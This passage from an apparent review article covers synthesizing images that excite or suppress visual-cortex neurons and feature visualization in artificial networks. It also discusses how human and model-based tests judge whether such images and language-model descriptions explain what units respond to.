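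The test against real responses was much narrower than the search. For each neuron, the team took the pictures with the highest and lowest predicted responses from a test set the monkeys had seen, which contained 75 pictures for V1 and 150 for V4. Neurons with low skewness responded strongly to the picture with the highest prediction and fired below their resting level for the one with the lowest. For neurons with high skewness, the model was no better than chance at finding the weakest response, because those neurons hardly respond to most pictures.

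The team checked the synthesized images, and the extremes from the large image sets, only on a second model. For V1 this was a retrained copy of the first model, and for V4 it was a network of a different design. Both second models ranked the least exciting images near the bottom of 200,000 comparison images, but they were trained on the same recordings as the first models and could make the same errors. The least exciting of 75 pictures is also much less extreme than an image optimized to suppress the neuron. The evidence that particular ordinary pictures suppress these neurons is therefore good, but the synthesized suppressive images still need to be tested in animals.

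*A tale of two tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) independently reports that neurons in primate visual cortex have both preferred and "anti-preferred" images. According to Karantzas and colleagues, that study recorded from V4 with electrode arrays whose signals can combine several neurons, and found no apparent relation between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it. Karantzas and colleagues separated individual neurons in macaques, so mixed signals are unlikely to explain their results there. They also used a model to search for extreme images in mice, and found the same pattern in 999 well-predicted neurons from V1 and two neighboring areas.

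In the reviews that eLife published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer called the study comprehensive and convincing. The other raised several doubts:

- Half of the V4 neurons failed the accuracy threshold, which the reviewer thought could undermine the V4 results. The researchers replied that V4 neurons have more complex preferences and that the models lacked the edges of the pictures and the preceding pictures. They argued that using only well-predicted neurons protected the conclusions.
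- The reviewer asked what the suppressive features are and how suppression arises. The reply listed the properties that vary, such as orientation and texture. The paper acknowledges that it has not measured how a neuron's exciting and suppressing features relate, or identified the circuit responsible.
- Equalizing contrast across images fully controls for it only if neurons respond linearly. The researchers agreed and wrote that some effects of contrast, especially on suppression, can't be ruled out.
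- The reviewer expected differences between mice and monkeys. The revised text says that the species differ in the complexity of their neurons' preferences and claims only that the general principle is shared.
- The reviewer suspected that the suppression would be visible directly in the recorded responses, without a model. The researchers answered by describing what models make possible, such as screening a million images.

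The researchers made these changes in the text without adding any analyses, and the reviewer accepted them. A direct analysis of the recorded responses would still be useful, since it wouldn't depend on the model.

An experimenter with only the MEI would have described such a neuron as a detector that stays quiet unless its feature appears. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second at rest, 30 in response to a certain curve, and 2 in response to a certain texture. A rate of 2 is then evidence that the texture is in the picture, but the experimenter couldn't learn this from the MEI. The experimenter would also probably overestimate the response to a picture containing both the curve and the texture.

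### Surroundings that strengthen or weaken the response

The pattern around a neuron's receptive field may produce no response by itself but still change the response to what is inside. To study this, experimenters can keep the MEI in place and search only for the pattern around it:

s₊ = argmax f(m · MEI + (1 − m) · s)

The mask m is 1 inside the MEI's outline and 0 outside, and s is the surrounding pattern. Replacing argmax with argmin gives the surround that weakens the response most.

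An ordinary MEI search covers the whole frame, but the center and the surround compete for the same limited contrast. Suppose a neuron's response is c(1 + 0.2s), where c is the contrast of the right pattern in the center and s is the contrast of a helpful surround. If c² + s² must equal 1, the best choice is c = 0.98 and s = 0.19, and the response is only 2% higher than with no surround. The ordinary search would therefore leave the surround faint, and trimming the MEI to its outline would remove it. If the surround has its own contrast limit, c and s can both be 1, and the response is 20% higher than with no surround. Reversing the surround makes the response 20% lower than with no surround.

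Experimenters have synthesized surrounds that strengthen or weaken the responses of neurons in mouse V1, and confirmed both effects in the animals. The surrounds that strengthened the response looked like natural continuations of the center pattern, for example extending a contour past the edge of the receptive field. Those that weakened it didn't match what would be expected around that pattern in natural scenes. Models of macaque V1 gave similar results.

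The models also accurately predicted the results of older experiments with striped gratings, in which a surround suppressed a neuron more when its stripes had the same orientation as those in the center. Those results seem to conflict with a preference for continuations. One explanation is that a V1 neuron's firing reflects how probable its preferred feature is given everything around it, and natural scenes contain more varied continuations than uniform stripes.

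These surround effects differ from bipartite invariance, although both divide the image into two regions. Ding and colleagues found that the fixed and variable parts had no consistent position relative to the classical receptive field. They also cite evidence that surround effects extend far beyond the MEI, while the fixed and variable parts both lie inside it.

Someone who knew only the MEI would expect a patch to produce the same response in any scene. This matters when they use the MEI to explain responses to whole photographs, where every patch has surroundings.

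### MEIs that change with the animal's state

In the 2019 mouse model, running and pupil size only multiply a neuron's response by a gain. Multiplying every response by the same number doesn't change which image gets the highest one, so that model would give the same MEI in every state even if the real neuron's preference changed. Franke, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, removed this restriction. They gave their network the running speed, the pupil size and its rate of change as inputs alongside the image, so that behavior could alter the preferred image itself:

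x*(b) = argmax f(x, b)

Here b describes the animal's behavior. The quiet state was a mouse standing still with a small pupil, at the 3rd percentile of both measures. The active state was at the 97th percentile of both.

The images had a green channel and an ultraviolet channel, because mice can see ultraviolet light. Franke and colleagues first ran an ordinary inception loop with the MEIs of 150 neurons, and more than 65% of the neurons responded most strongly to their own MEI. They then computed MEIs for the quiet and active states. Nearly all neurons preferred greenish images in the quiet state, but preferences shifted toward ultraviolet in the active state in all six mice, most clearly among neurons that respond to the upper part of the visual field. The shapes in the MEIs hardly changed between states.

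The shift was fast. In four of the six mice, it was already present in models trained on active periods from only the first second after the pupil began to widen.

To confirm the shift in the animals, the team mapped receptive fields with flashed spots and averaged the responses separately for small and large pupils. The responses also showed a shift toward ultraviolet, but in the front part of V1, which processes the lower visual field, the shift appeared only when the team compared more extreme pupil sizes.

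Arousal changes brain chemistry as well as pupil size, so Franke and colleagues used eye drops to separate the two effects. Atropine, which widens the pupil, shifted the preferred color of cortical neurons toward ultraviolet even when the mouse was standing still. The team concludes that the pupil alone causes the shift. A wider pupil lets in enough light for vision to switch from rods, which are sensitive to green, to cones, many of which are sensitive to ultraviolet. The shift may help mice spot birds of prey against the sky.

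An experimenter who computed one MEI from a mostly quiet mouse would have concluded that these neurons prefer green. If the mouse ran more on the second day, the MEI might excite the neurons less than predicted, and the experimenter might blame how the model handled shape when only the color was wrong.

### Choosing what to test when time is short

Synthesizing these images takes only computing time, so experimenters can make all of them overnight and limit how many they show. At 0.9 seconds per presentation, a single showing of 20 images for each of 50 neurons takes 15 minutes.

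The varied set should usually be tested first. Ding and colleagues found that 20 varied images shown once each gave about the same average response as one of them shown 20 times, so the set takes no longer to test than one well-repeated image. But the average can hide a few images that fail, so a claim about a particular image still needs repeats. Testing the controls altered in random directions would take another 15 minutes. Without them, a strong response to the set might mean only that the neuron isn't very selective.

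The least exciting images are the next to test, if the neurons fire at rest. The first day's recordings include the firing rate before each picture and the spread of responses, so the experimenters can leave out neurons whose firing rate is already too low to drop. Testing a few well-chosen neurons with many repeats would be especially valuable because synthesized suppressive images have rarely been tested in animals.

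If a camera and treadmill are already recording the animal's behavior, experimenters can check for effects of state without extra presentations. They can compute separate MEIs for quiet and active periods and sort the second day's trials by state. This should be the first step for mice viewing color images, but it is less urgent for grayscale images, since the shapes changed little.

Testing surrounds can usually wait. It requires showing each neuron its MEI alone, with the strengthening surround, and with the weakening surround. At 20 repeats of each, this would take 45 minutes for 50 neurons. Surrounds are worth testing first when the aim is to explain responses to whole scenes, or when the model predicts a neuron's responses to cropped photographs much better than to uncropped ones.

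## The same procedure on artificial networks: feature visualization and its tests

Interpretability researchers don't have to limit the number of images they use or build a predictive model of the unit, because they can compute the gradient of its activation directly. The image produced by feature visualization therefore does excite the unit, with no risk of error from a predictive model. It is less certain whether a person can learn from the image how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, which is what researchers usually want to know.

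The flawed model from the two-pixel examples predicted a response of 10.4 to an image that excited the neuron only weakly. A unit in an artificial network with the same weights, (10, −3), would actually produce that response. A person who saw the image would conclude that the unit detects contrast between neighboring pixels. But in photographs where the two pixels are equal, its response would depend only on their brightness.

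### The method from 2009 to 2017

In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed computing the input that most activates a unit instead of looking for it among existing images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses their update rule:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here f is the unit's activation for image x, and η is the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that this rule alone, applied to a network that classifies photographs, produces an image dominated by fine-grained noise. They don't fully understand why, but they attribute the noise partly to layers that shrink the image by skipping or merging positions, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

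Most of the notable papers that followed introduced a new regularizer, a way to keep noise out of the image. Some penalized differences between neighboring pixels or blurred the image after each step. Others searched only among images that a generator network could produce. Experimenters later used both approaches on real neurons, with the same drawbacks.

A third kind of regularizer, much less common in work on neurons, randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They could use such large shifts because they usually maximized a whole channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image. A V1 neuron responds to one small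 patch of the scene, and a simple cell can stop responding when the stripes that excite it move by half a cycle, so large random shifts would blur away the pattern the experimenters were looking for.

Researchers studying real neurons average several trained copies of the predictive model to reduce the influence of any one copy's quirks. Averaging would make little sense for an artificial unit, because the quirks of its network are part of what the researchers are studying. Experiments on neurons also hold contrast fixed, while feature visualization often controls it more loosely. *SALVE* (2025), for example, subtracts a penalty for large pixel values.

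Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search by describing the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescaling the waves so that all had equal energy. A step in these coordinates changes the coarse structure more and the fine structure less. Walker and colleagues similarly weakened the fine-grained part of the gradient. In principle, changing the coordinates leaves the best image unchanged and only affects which of many local peaks the search reaches, but the pictures look very different.

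Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximizing a class's score rather than its probability. A classifier computes each probability from the scores of all the classes, so the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to lower the other classes' scores.

### Several images for one unit

A single image can give the wrong idea of a unit even if nothing went wrong in computing it. Olah and colleagues therefore computed several images at once and rewarded them for differing in texture. They added this term to the objective:

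C = −Σₐ Σ_b≠ₐ (Gₐ · G_b) / (|Gₐ| |G_b|)

Gₐ is a list of numbers that records which filters in a layer tend to respond at the same places in image a. Images with similar textures have similar lists, which lowers C.

For one unit, the ordinary search produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that excited the unit broadly supported this description, including one of a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took units like this one as a sign that single units may not be the right things to interpret.

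Ding and colleagues later did much the same for mouse neurons, but they required every image to evoke a minimum response, a requirement the 2017 objective lacks. Olah and colleagues warn that rewarding variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes, to the images.

Olah and colleagues preferred synthesizing images by optimization to collecting the photographs that excite a unit most, because photographs mix the features that cause a response with those that merely accompany them. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". But if their argument is right, tests should show that synthetic images help people predict what a unit does, and help more than photographs do.

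### Asking people to predict a unit's response

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on units inside a network. The test used Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the object-recognition network that Olah and colleagues had visualized. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. In a third condition, participants saw no references.

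Photographs, which the experimenters meant as a simple baseline, worked better than synthetic images. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often highly confident when they were right. A second experiment gave the same result. Experts did no better than other participants, and units picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

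The photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural inputs. The task was also easy in one respect, because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Participants only had to recognize which one resembled the references, without working out which part of it mattered.

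Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate causes, they should be especially useful for this task.

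The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the study's lead authors. Each crowdworker saw either no references or only one kind: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

| Test | Synthetic references | Natural references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | 82% | 92% | Near chance |
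| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| The same 23 people, one reference image | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, crowdworkers | 67% | 66% to 67% | 60% |

Chance is 50% in every row. In the last row, the natural references include the mixed and blurred versions. Synthetic images raised accuracy by 7 percentage points compared with no references, but photographs helped just as much. Participants could have reached 63% without any references by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or the one whose patch hid a more uniform area.

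These results count against the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes. They don't show that synthetic images are useless, and the second task may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference between the methods. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover a curve or a scattered texture. In some pairs the two patches had similar effects, and participants tended to do better when the effects differed more. Even the experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points above the crowdworkers. Accuracy also depended heavily on the unit. Both studies tested only the 2017 method on a single network.

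### Comparing activity inside the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for a test that didn't depend on human judgment. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

They used the last layer of Inception-V1, where the right answer is known because training assigns each unit to one class. For every layer, they measured how well the activity caused by one image correlated with the activity caused by another. They then placed the visualizations on a scale:

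similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_diff the average between photographs of different classes, and s_vis the average between photographs of a class and the visualization of that class. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and a cat photograph and the cat visualization at 0.32. The visualization then scores only 0.1, because it correlates with the cat photograph only slightly more than the airplane does.

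The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple properties such as color, but the low scores extended to middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

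The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Photographs of airplanes resemble one another partly because they contain sky, so a visualization that correctly left out the sky would score lower, even though Olah and colleagues wanted optimization to leave out things that merely accompany an object. The check also covered class units at the end of the network, whose images must pass through every layer. The result is weaker evidence about units in early layers, which depend on only a few layers before them. Still, the scores are so low over so many layers that missing backgrounds are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

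### What the highest and lowest responses leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization is guaranteed to help a user predict a unit's responses. They assumed a perfect search, which gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations for a unit f, along with both activation values. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

One strategy always works to some extent. If the user guesses halfway between the two activations every time, the error can never exceed half the distance between them:

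error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem shows that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller worst error. For any rule the user applies to the two images, and for any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme images and activations on which the rule's worst error is at least this large. This holds even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or that its activation only rises as the inputs rise.

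The functions x and x¹⁰ on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a user who knows only the extremes can't tell them apart. But at x = 0.9, x¹⁰ is only about 0.35. If x¹⁰⁰ replaces x¹⁰, the two values at x = 0.95 are 0.95 and less than 0.01, so any single guess must be wrong by at least 0.47 for one of the functions.

A second theorem concerns an easier question, in which the user only has to say whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. In the same example, x at 0.9 is closer to its maximum while x¹⁰ is closer to its minimum, so knowing the extremes isn't enough to answer this question either.

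The extremes are enough in only a few cases, when the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. They also answer the easier question if the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough between similar images.

Linear functions of two or more pixels are not among the exceptions. Take two units with activations 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. Both are lowest for the image (0, 0) and highest for (1, 1), but for the image (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. If the search fixes the image's length instead of limiting each pixel's range, as in the earlier two-pixel examples, the best image for a linear unit has the same pattern as the unit's weights and reveals them completely. For nonlinear units in general, fixing the length doesn't solve the problem.

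The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and it applies to any function of an image, including a neuron's response. It doesn't imply that visualizations are usually uninformative. The participants who reached 82% with synthetic images had learned something from them, although they were tested only on photographs near the two extremes. Between the extremes, a user has to assume how the unit behaves and test that assumption separately.

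Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations while barely changing how it handles photographs. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining them with other methods.

### Curve detectors

The most thorough example of that approach, *Curve Detectors* (2020), predates the criticism. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1 whose visualizations showed curves at different angles. They asked whether images that maximize a neuron's response represent how it usually behaves. A neuron might respond strongly to curves and also weakly to something quite different, which a search for the maximum would miss.

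They focused on one of the ten neurons and collected photographs from across its range of activation. The photographs that excited it most contained curves like the one in the visualization. Curves that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle excited it less, and straight lines hardly excited it. The photographs that inhibited it most contained curves facing another way.

One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 photographs into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups matched the activations well, but the neuron was inactive or barely active most of the time. The team therefore weighted each photograph by how much it activated the neuron, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attribute the rest to noise and labeling errors, since many of the other photographs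 turned out to contain faint curves.

Photographs could also have misled the team, because many of those that excited the neuron most showed clocks. The team traced the activation back to the previous layer, where each unit's contribution is its activity times its weight, and found that the rim of the clock was responsible.

They also borrowed two methods from neuroscience. First, they rotated photographs to plot each neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its activation changes with angle. Each neuron had a single peak, and the next neuron started responding as one stopped, so the ten together covered nearly all orientations. Second, they drew artificial curves and varied their angle, curvature and color, though color hardly affected the activation. The most effective drawings excited the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and their shapes resembled its feature visualization.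 Drawings of sharp corners excited it less, and rounding the corners raised the activation. But very small changes in a drawing sometimes altered the activation greatly, so the neuron is a less reliable curve detector than the smooth tuning curves suggest.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then read the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network of their own. This is a different kind of evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing the right test images.

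Here the visualization had suggested the right answer. Cammarata and colleagues report that they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, then spent months checking. Curves are also a favorable case because they are easy to draw and vary one property at a time, which no one could do for the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Even so, the account of curves was incomplete. Researchers using newer tools have found further curve features in the same network that no single neuron represents.

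The visualizations also contained short lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues point out that a synthesized image for a neuron in macaque V4 showed something similar, though they call this weak evidence of a shared feature.

### Newer ways to compute the image

The 2017 method works less well on larger networks, where it tends to fill the image with repeated fragments. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO to address this. Like Olah and colleagues' method, MACO treats the image as a sum of waves, but it fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and adjusts only where the crests fall. This prevents noise from accumulating at fine scales without needing a generator.

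*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image to reference photographs instead of maximizing activation. The photographs either show one class or are cropped to the parts that excite a unit most. The program adjusts the image until it produces the same distribution of activity in several layers as the photographs do. Repeated fragments would cause too many strong activations, so the program removes them. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to activity that contributes to the unit being studied, which keeps out grass, for instance, when the unit detects birds' beaks.

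Görgün and colleagues had each network classify the visualizations of its own classes. ResNet50 assigned 21% of the images made by the 2017 method to the intended class, compared with 29% for MACO and 99.9% for VITAL. The older methods can do poorly on this test because they maximize the intended class's score without preventing another class from scoring even higher. Bashivan and colleagues faced a similar problem in monkeys, where an image that excited one V4 site could also excite its neighbors. An image that strongly excites a unit may therefore reveal little about what distinguishes that unit from others.

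In a study with 58 people, participants rated how well visualizations matched a class name or a set of photographs, and described others in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but it had an advantage in the comparison with photographs because it makes its images resemble photographs that excite the unit. It should also do well on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, because it optimizes something close to what that check measures. Since Borowski and colleagues found that people predict well from photographs alone, a harder test would compare VITAL's images with its own reference photographs.

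### Visualizing sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers now visualize features instead of units, because units that respond to both cats and cars are hard to describe. To find these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing more consistently than a unit does. Gradient ascent still works because a feature's activation is also differentiable. *SALVE* visualizes such features using the traditional smoothing and random transformations.

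Two 2026 papers extend feature visualization beyond image classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside diffusion models. It first strengthens a feature while the model generates a picture, then refines the result for 100 steps, which takes about a minute per feature. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for the text that most activates a feature of a language model. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the search needs methods other than plain gradient ascent.

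Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question whether the best image is the right thing to look for. The most extreme case can be quite unlike the typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences contain about 60. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample from a distribution of images:

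q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how much weight the activation gets. At β = 0 the samples are natural images. As β grows, they activate the feature more and look less natural. Zhou and colleagues draw the samples by guiding a diffusion model, much as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did for V4 neurons.

They also see problems with collecting photographs. If a researcher takes every photograph above some threshold, most will be barely above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. Taking only the top few may again show a handful of extreme cases.

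To test the method, they visualized 100 random features of DINOv3, a large vision model, and adjusted each technique so that the images activated the features about equally. Without knowing which method had made the images, four people and two AI models scored them from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared meaning. The people's scores averaged 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for the new method.

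These ratings measure clarity, and a set of images can convey a clear idea that is wrong. Some of the improvement may come from the diffusion model, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge can favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The published ratings don't include photographs, although photographs had outperformed synthetic images in 2020. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* relies on visual comparison because researchers still have no accepted measure of whether people can interpret an image.

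*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) examined features in vision transformers. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patch of a photograph where it is most active, but these networks mix information from all parts of an image, so the cause may lie elsewhere. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. When Han and colleagues inserted patches and measured the feature's activation, the patches chosen by their method restored or suppressed it more effectively than the most active patches did.

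## Putting a neuron's preference into words and testing the description

Someone still has to interpret the images. If the photographs that most excite a neuron all contain a dark round shape on a pale background, the neuron may be responding to the shape, the contrast or the shine on the shape's surface. A person can interpret the images for a few dozen neurons, but a digital twin may model thousands, so researchers now have language models write the descriptions.

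Researchers first automated these descriptions for units in artificial neural networks. As *Letting the neural code speak* recounts, early methods matched each unit to a fixed list of concepts that people had labeled. Later methods let a model describe a unit freely, and by 2023 language models could both write and score descriptions of units in other language models. However, a good score can mean little, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores fail to distinguish trained networks from networks with random weights.

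### From photographs to a paragraph

*Letting the neural code speak* applies the approach to 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques, using twins fitted to the recordings from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. For each neuron, the team did the following:

1. They used the twin to predict the neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, all with the same contrast inside the receptive field.
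2. They took the 15 photographs with the highest predictions. If the neuron's responses were spread widely enough to show suppression, they also took the 15 with the lowest.
3. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, describe each photograph in enough detail for someone to redraw it.
4. They gave the 15 captions, without the photographs, to the same model, which wrote one paragraph on what the photographs had in common, what could vary, and how large the important feature was. The suppressing photographs got a paragraph of their own.
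5. They had Gemini turn each paragraph into 15 varied prompts, and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, made one picture from each prompt.
6. They rotated each picture to many angles, shifted it by up to 1.5% of its width, resized it by up to 10%, and had the twin score every version. The best version counted.

The method uses captions because current models compare many images poorly but summarize many texts well. To check that the captions kept the visual detail, the team generated pictures from them. The generated pictures were much more similar to the original photographs than to random ones.

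Gemini described one V4 neuron's preferred feature as eye-like, round and glossy with a bright highlight. Its descriptions of V1 neurons mention edges at some angle, the spacing of stripes, and whether the feature is lighter or darker than its background. The team told Gemini only that the images excited a neuron in "a vision model", so these terms did not come from the prompt. The team treats the V1 descriptions as a positive control, since neuroscientists have known for decades that V1 neurons respond to these properties.

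The control is weak because a description that gave the wrong angle would have passed as easily as one that gave the right angle. Image generators can't reliably draw an edge at a requested angle, so the team rotated every picture through a full circle. Orientation is the best-known property of V1 neurons and the easiest to measure independently, so comparing the described angle directly with each neuron's measured orientation would have been a much better test.

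### What the percentages count

In both areas, 96.1% of neurons had a generated picture that scored above the 95th percentile of the 1.2 million photographs. With random photographs, fewer than 10% of neurons reached that level. Pictures made from the suppressing descriptions fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, but for only 56.6% of the V1 neurons.

A neuron passes if at least one of its 15 pictures passes in its best position. The random photographs went through the same rotations, shifts and changes of size, so this search can't by itself explain the difference. But the paper doesn't state how many random photographs each neuron got. This matters because the chance that at least one of 15 random photographs lands above the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, even before any search over positions. The reported 8% to 9% is much closer to what we would expect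 from a single random photograph per neuron, or from a typical score across several, than from the best of 15.

The last column of the table gives the chance for the best of 15 random photographs, calculated in the same way.

| Aim | Threshold | Pictures from the description | Random photographs, as reported | Best of 15 random photographs, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excite V4 neurons | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% | 54% |
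| Excite V4 neurons | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0% | 14% |
| Suppress V4 neurons | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% | 54% |
| Suppress V4 neurons | Below 1st | 78.9% | 0% | 14% |
| Excite V1 neurons | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% | 54% |
| Excite V1 neurons | Above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Suppress V1 neurons | Below 10th | 59.5% | 43.8% | 79% |
| Suppress V1 neurons | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% | 54% |
| Suppress V1 neurons | Below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% | 14% |

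The exciting descriptions and the V4 suppressing descriptions still do well against this stricter standard, most clearly at the 99th and 1st percentiles. The true margin is probably smaller, because searching over positions gives each random photograph extra chances. If the search amounted to five independent tries per photograph, the 14% would become 53%.

The descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons look worse. For about 40% of the neurons, none of the 15 pictures fell below the 10th percentile, whereas at least one of 15 random photographs would do so 79% of the time. The descriptions of these neurons seem to have been misleading rather than just vague. Yet for nearly half of the neurons, at least one picture fell below the 1st percentile, so the descriptions tended either to work very well or to fail.

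A simulation in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* may help explain the failures. The images that least excited a simulated simple cell had the same orientation as those that most excited it, and differed only in where the light and dark stripes fell. A caption such as "fine diagonal stripes" fits both. *Letting the neural code speak* suggests other possible reasons, including that many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, so one paragraph can't cover them all.

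The 95th percentile is also a low threshold for testing a description of the images that most excite a neuron. Of the 1.2 million photographs, 60,000 lie above it, while the description came from only the top 15. The team acknowledges that reaching the same tail as the original photographs is a weaker result than matching them. In the mouse V1 experiment by Walker and colleagues, only 1.6% of photographs had a predicted response more than half as strong as the MEI's. If macaque neurons are similar, a picture could pass the 95th-percentile test while evoking less than half the strongest response.

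The percentages also exclude the 16% of V1 neurons and 48% of V4 neurons whose responses the twins predicted too poorly. If those neurons are included, about 81% of all recorded V1 neurons and about half of all recorded V4 neurons had a description of what excites them that passed the test. The suppression tests covered even fewer neurons, 343 in V1 and 166 in V4.

Random photographs are also a weak comparison because a generated picture usually has one clear feature at a suitable size, which might excite many V4 neurons whatever the description says. Pictures made from other neurons' descriptions would control for this, just as other neurons' MEIs do in an inception loop. The team's closest check compared two measures of how similar each pair of neurons was, one based on predicted responses to the neurons' strongest photographs and the other on predicted responses to the generated pictures.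 The two measures correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, so the descriptions preserve a fair amount of what distinguishes one neuron from another in V4, and less in V1.

### When the model checks its own account

All these scores come from the twin. The monkeys never saw the generated pictures, and the real neurons influenced the result only through the twin's training data and the exclusion of poorly predicted neurons.

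Even a harmless amount of error makes the twin's evaluation too favorable. Suppose a neuron's predicted and true responses correlate at 0.5 across images, and both follow a bell curve. An image at the 95th percentile of the predictions is 1.64 standard deviations above average. The neuron's true response to such images would average only 0.82 standard deviations above its mean, or about the 79th percentile. Real responses don't follow a bell curve, so the exact figures will differ, but the true responses will still fall short whenever the twin is imperfect.

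An error in what the twin has learned is more serious, because every step can repeat it. The V4 twin uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the 1.2 million photographs. A V4 neuron might, for example, respond to any dark disc. If the network's features include a good detector for animals' eyes but only a poor one for plain discs, the twin will use the eye detector. The strongest photographs will then show eyes, Gemini will describe eyes, Imagen will draw eyes, and the twin will score those images highly. A plain black disc might excite the real neuron just as much, but the twin would give it a low score.

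The team acknowledges that overlapping training data can inflate the results. Gemini and Imagen also learned from data that overlap heavily with ImageNet, so features that are common there are easy for all the models to handle. Random photographs score much lower on the same twin, which shows that the descriptions carry information about the twin's predictions for each neuron. This comparison doesn't test whether the real neuron responds as predicted. The team calls experiments in animals an essential next step, and also proposes trying images unlike ordinary photographs and twins whose features come from other data.

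### Descriptions tested in the human brain

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) both described what parts of the brain respond to and tested those descriptions in the brain, using language instead of pictures. Three volunteers listened to 20 hours of stories in an MRI scanner. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue containing many neurons, the team fitted a model that predicted its response from a language model's internal activity as the language model processed the same words.

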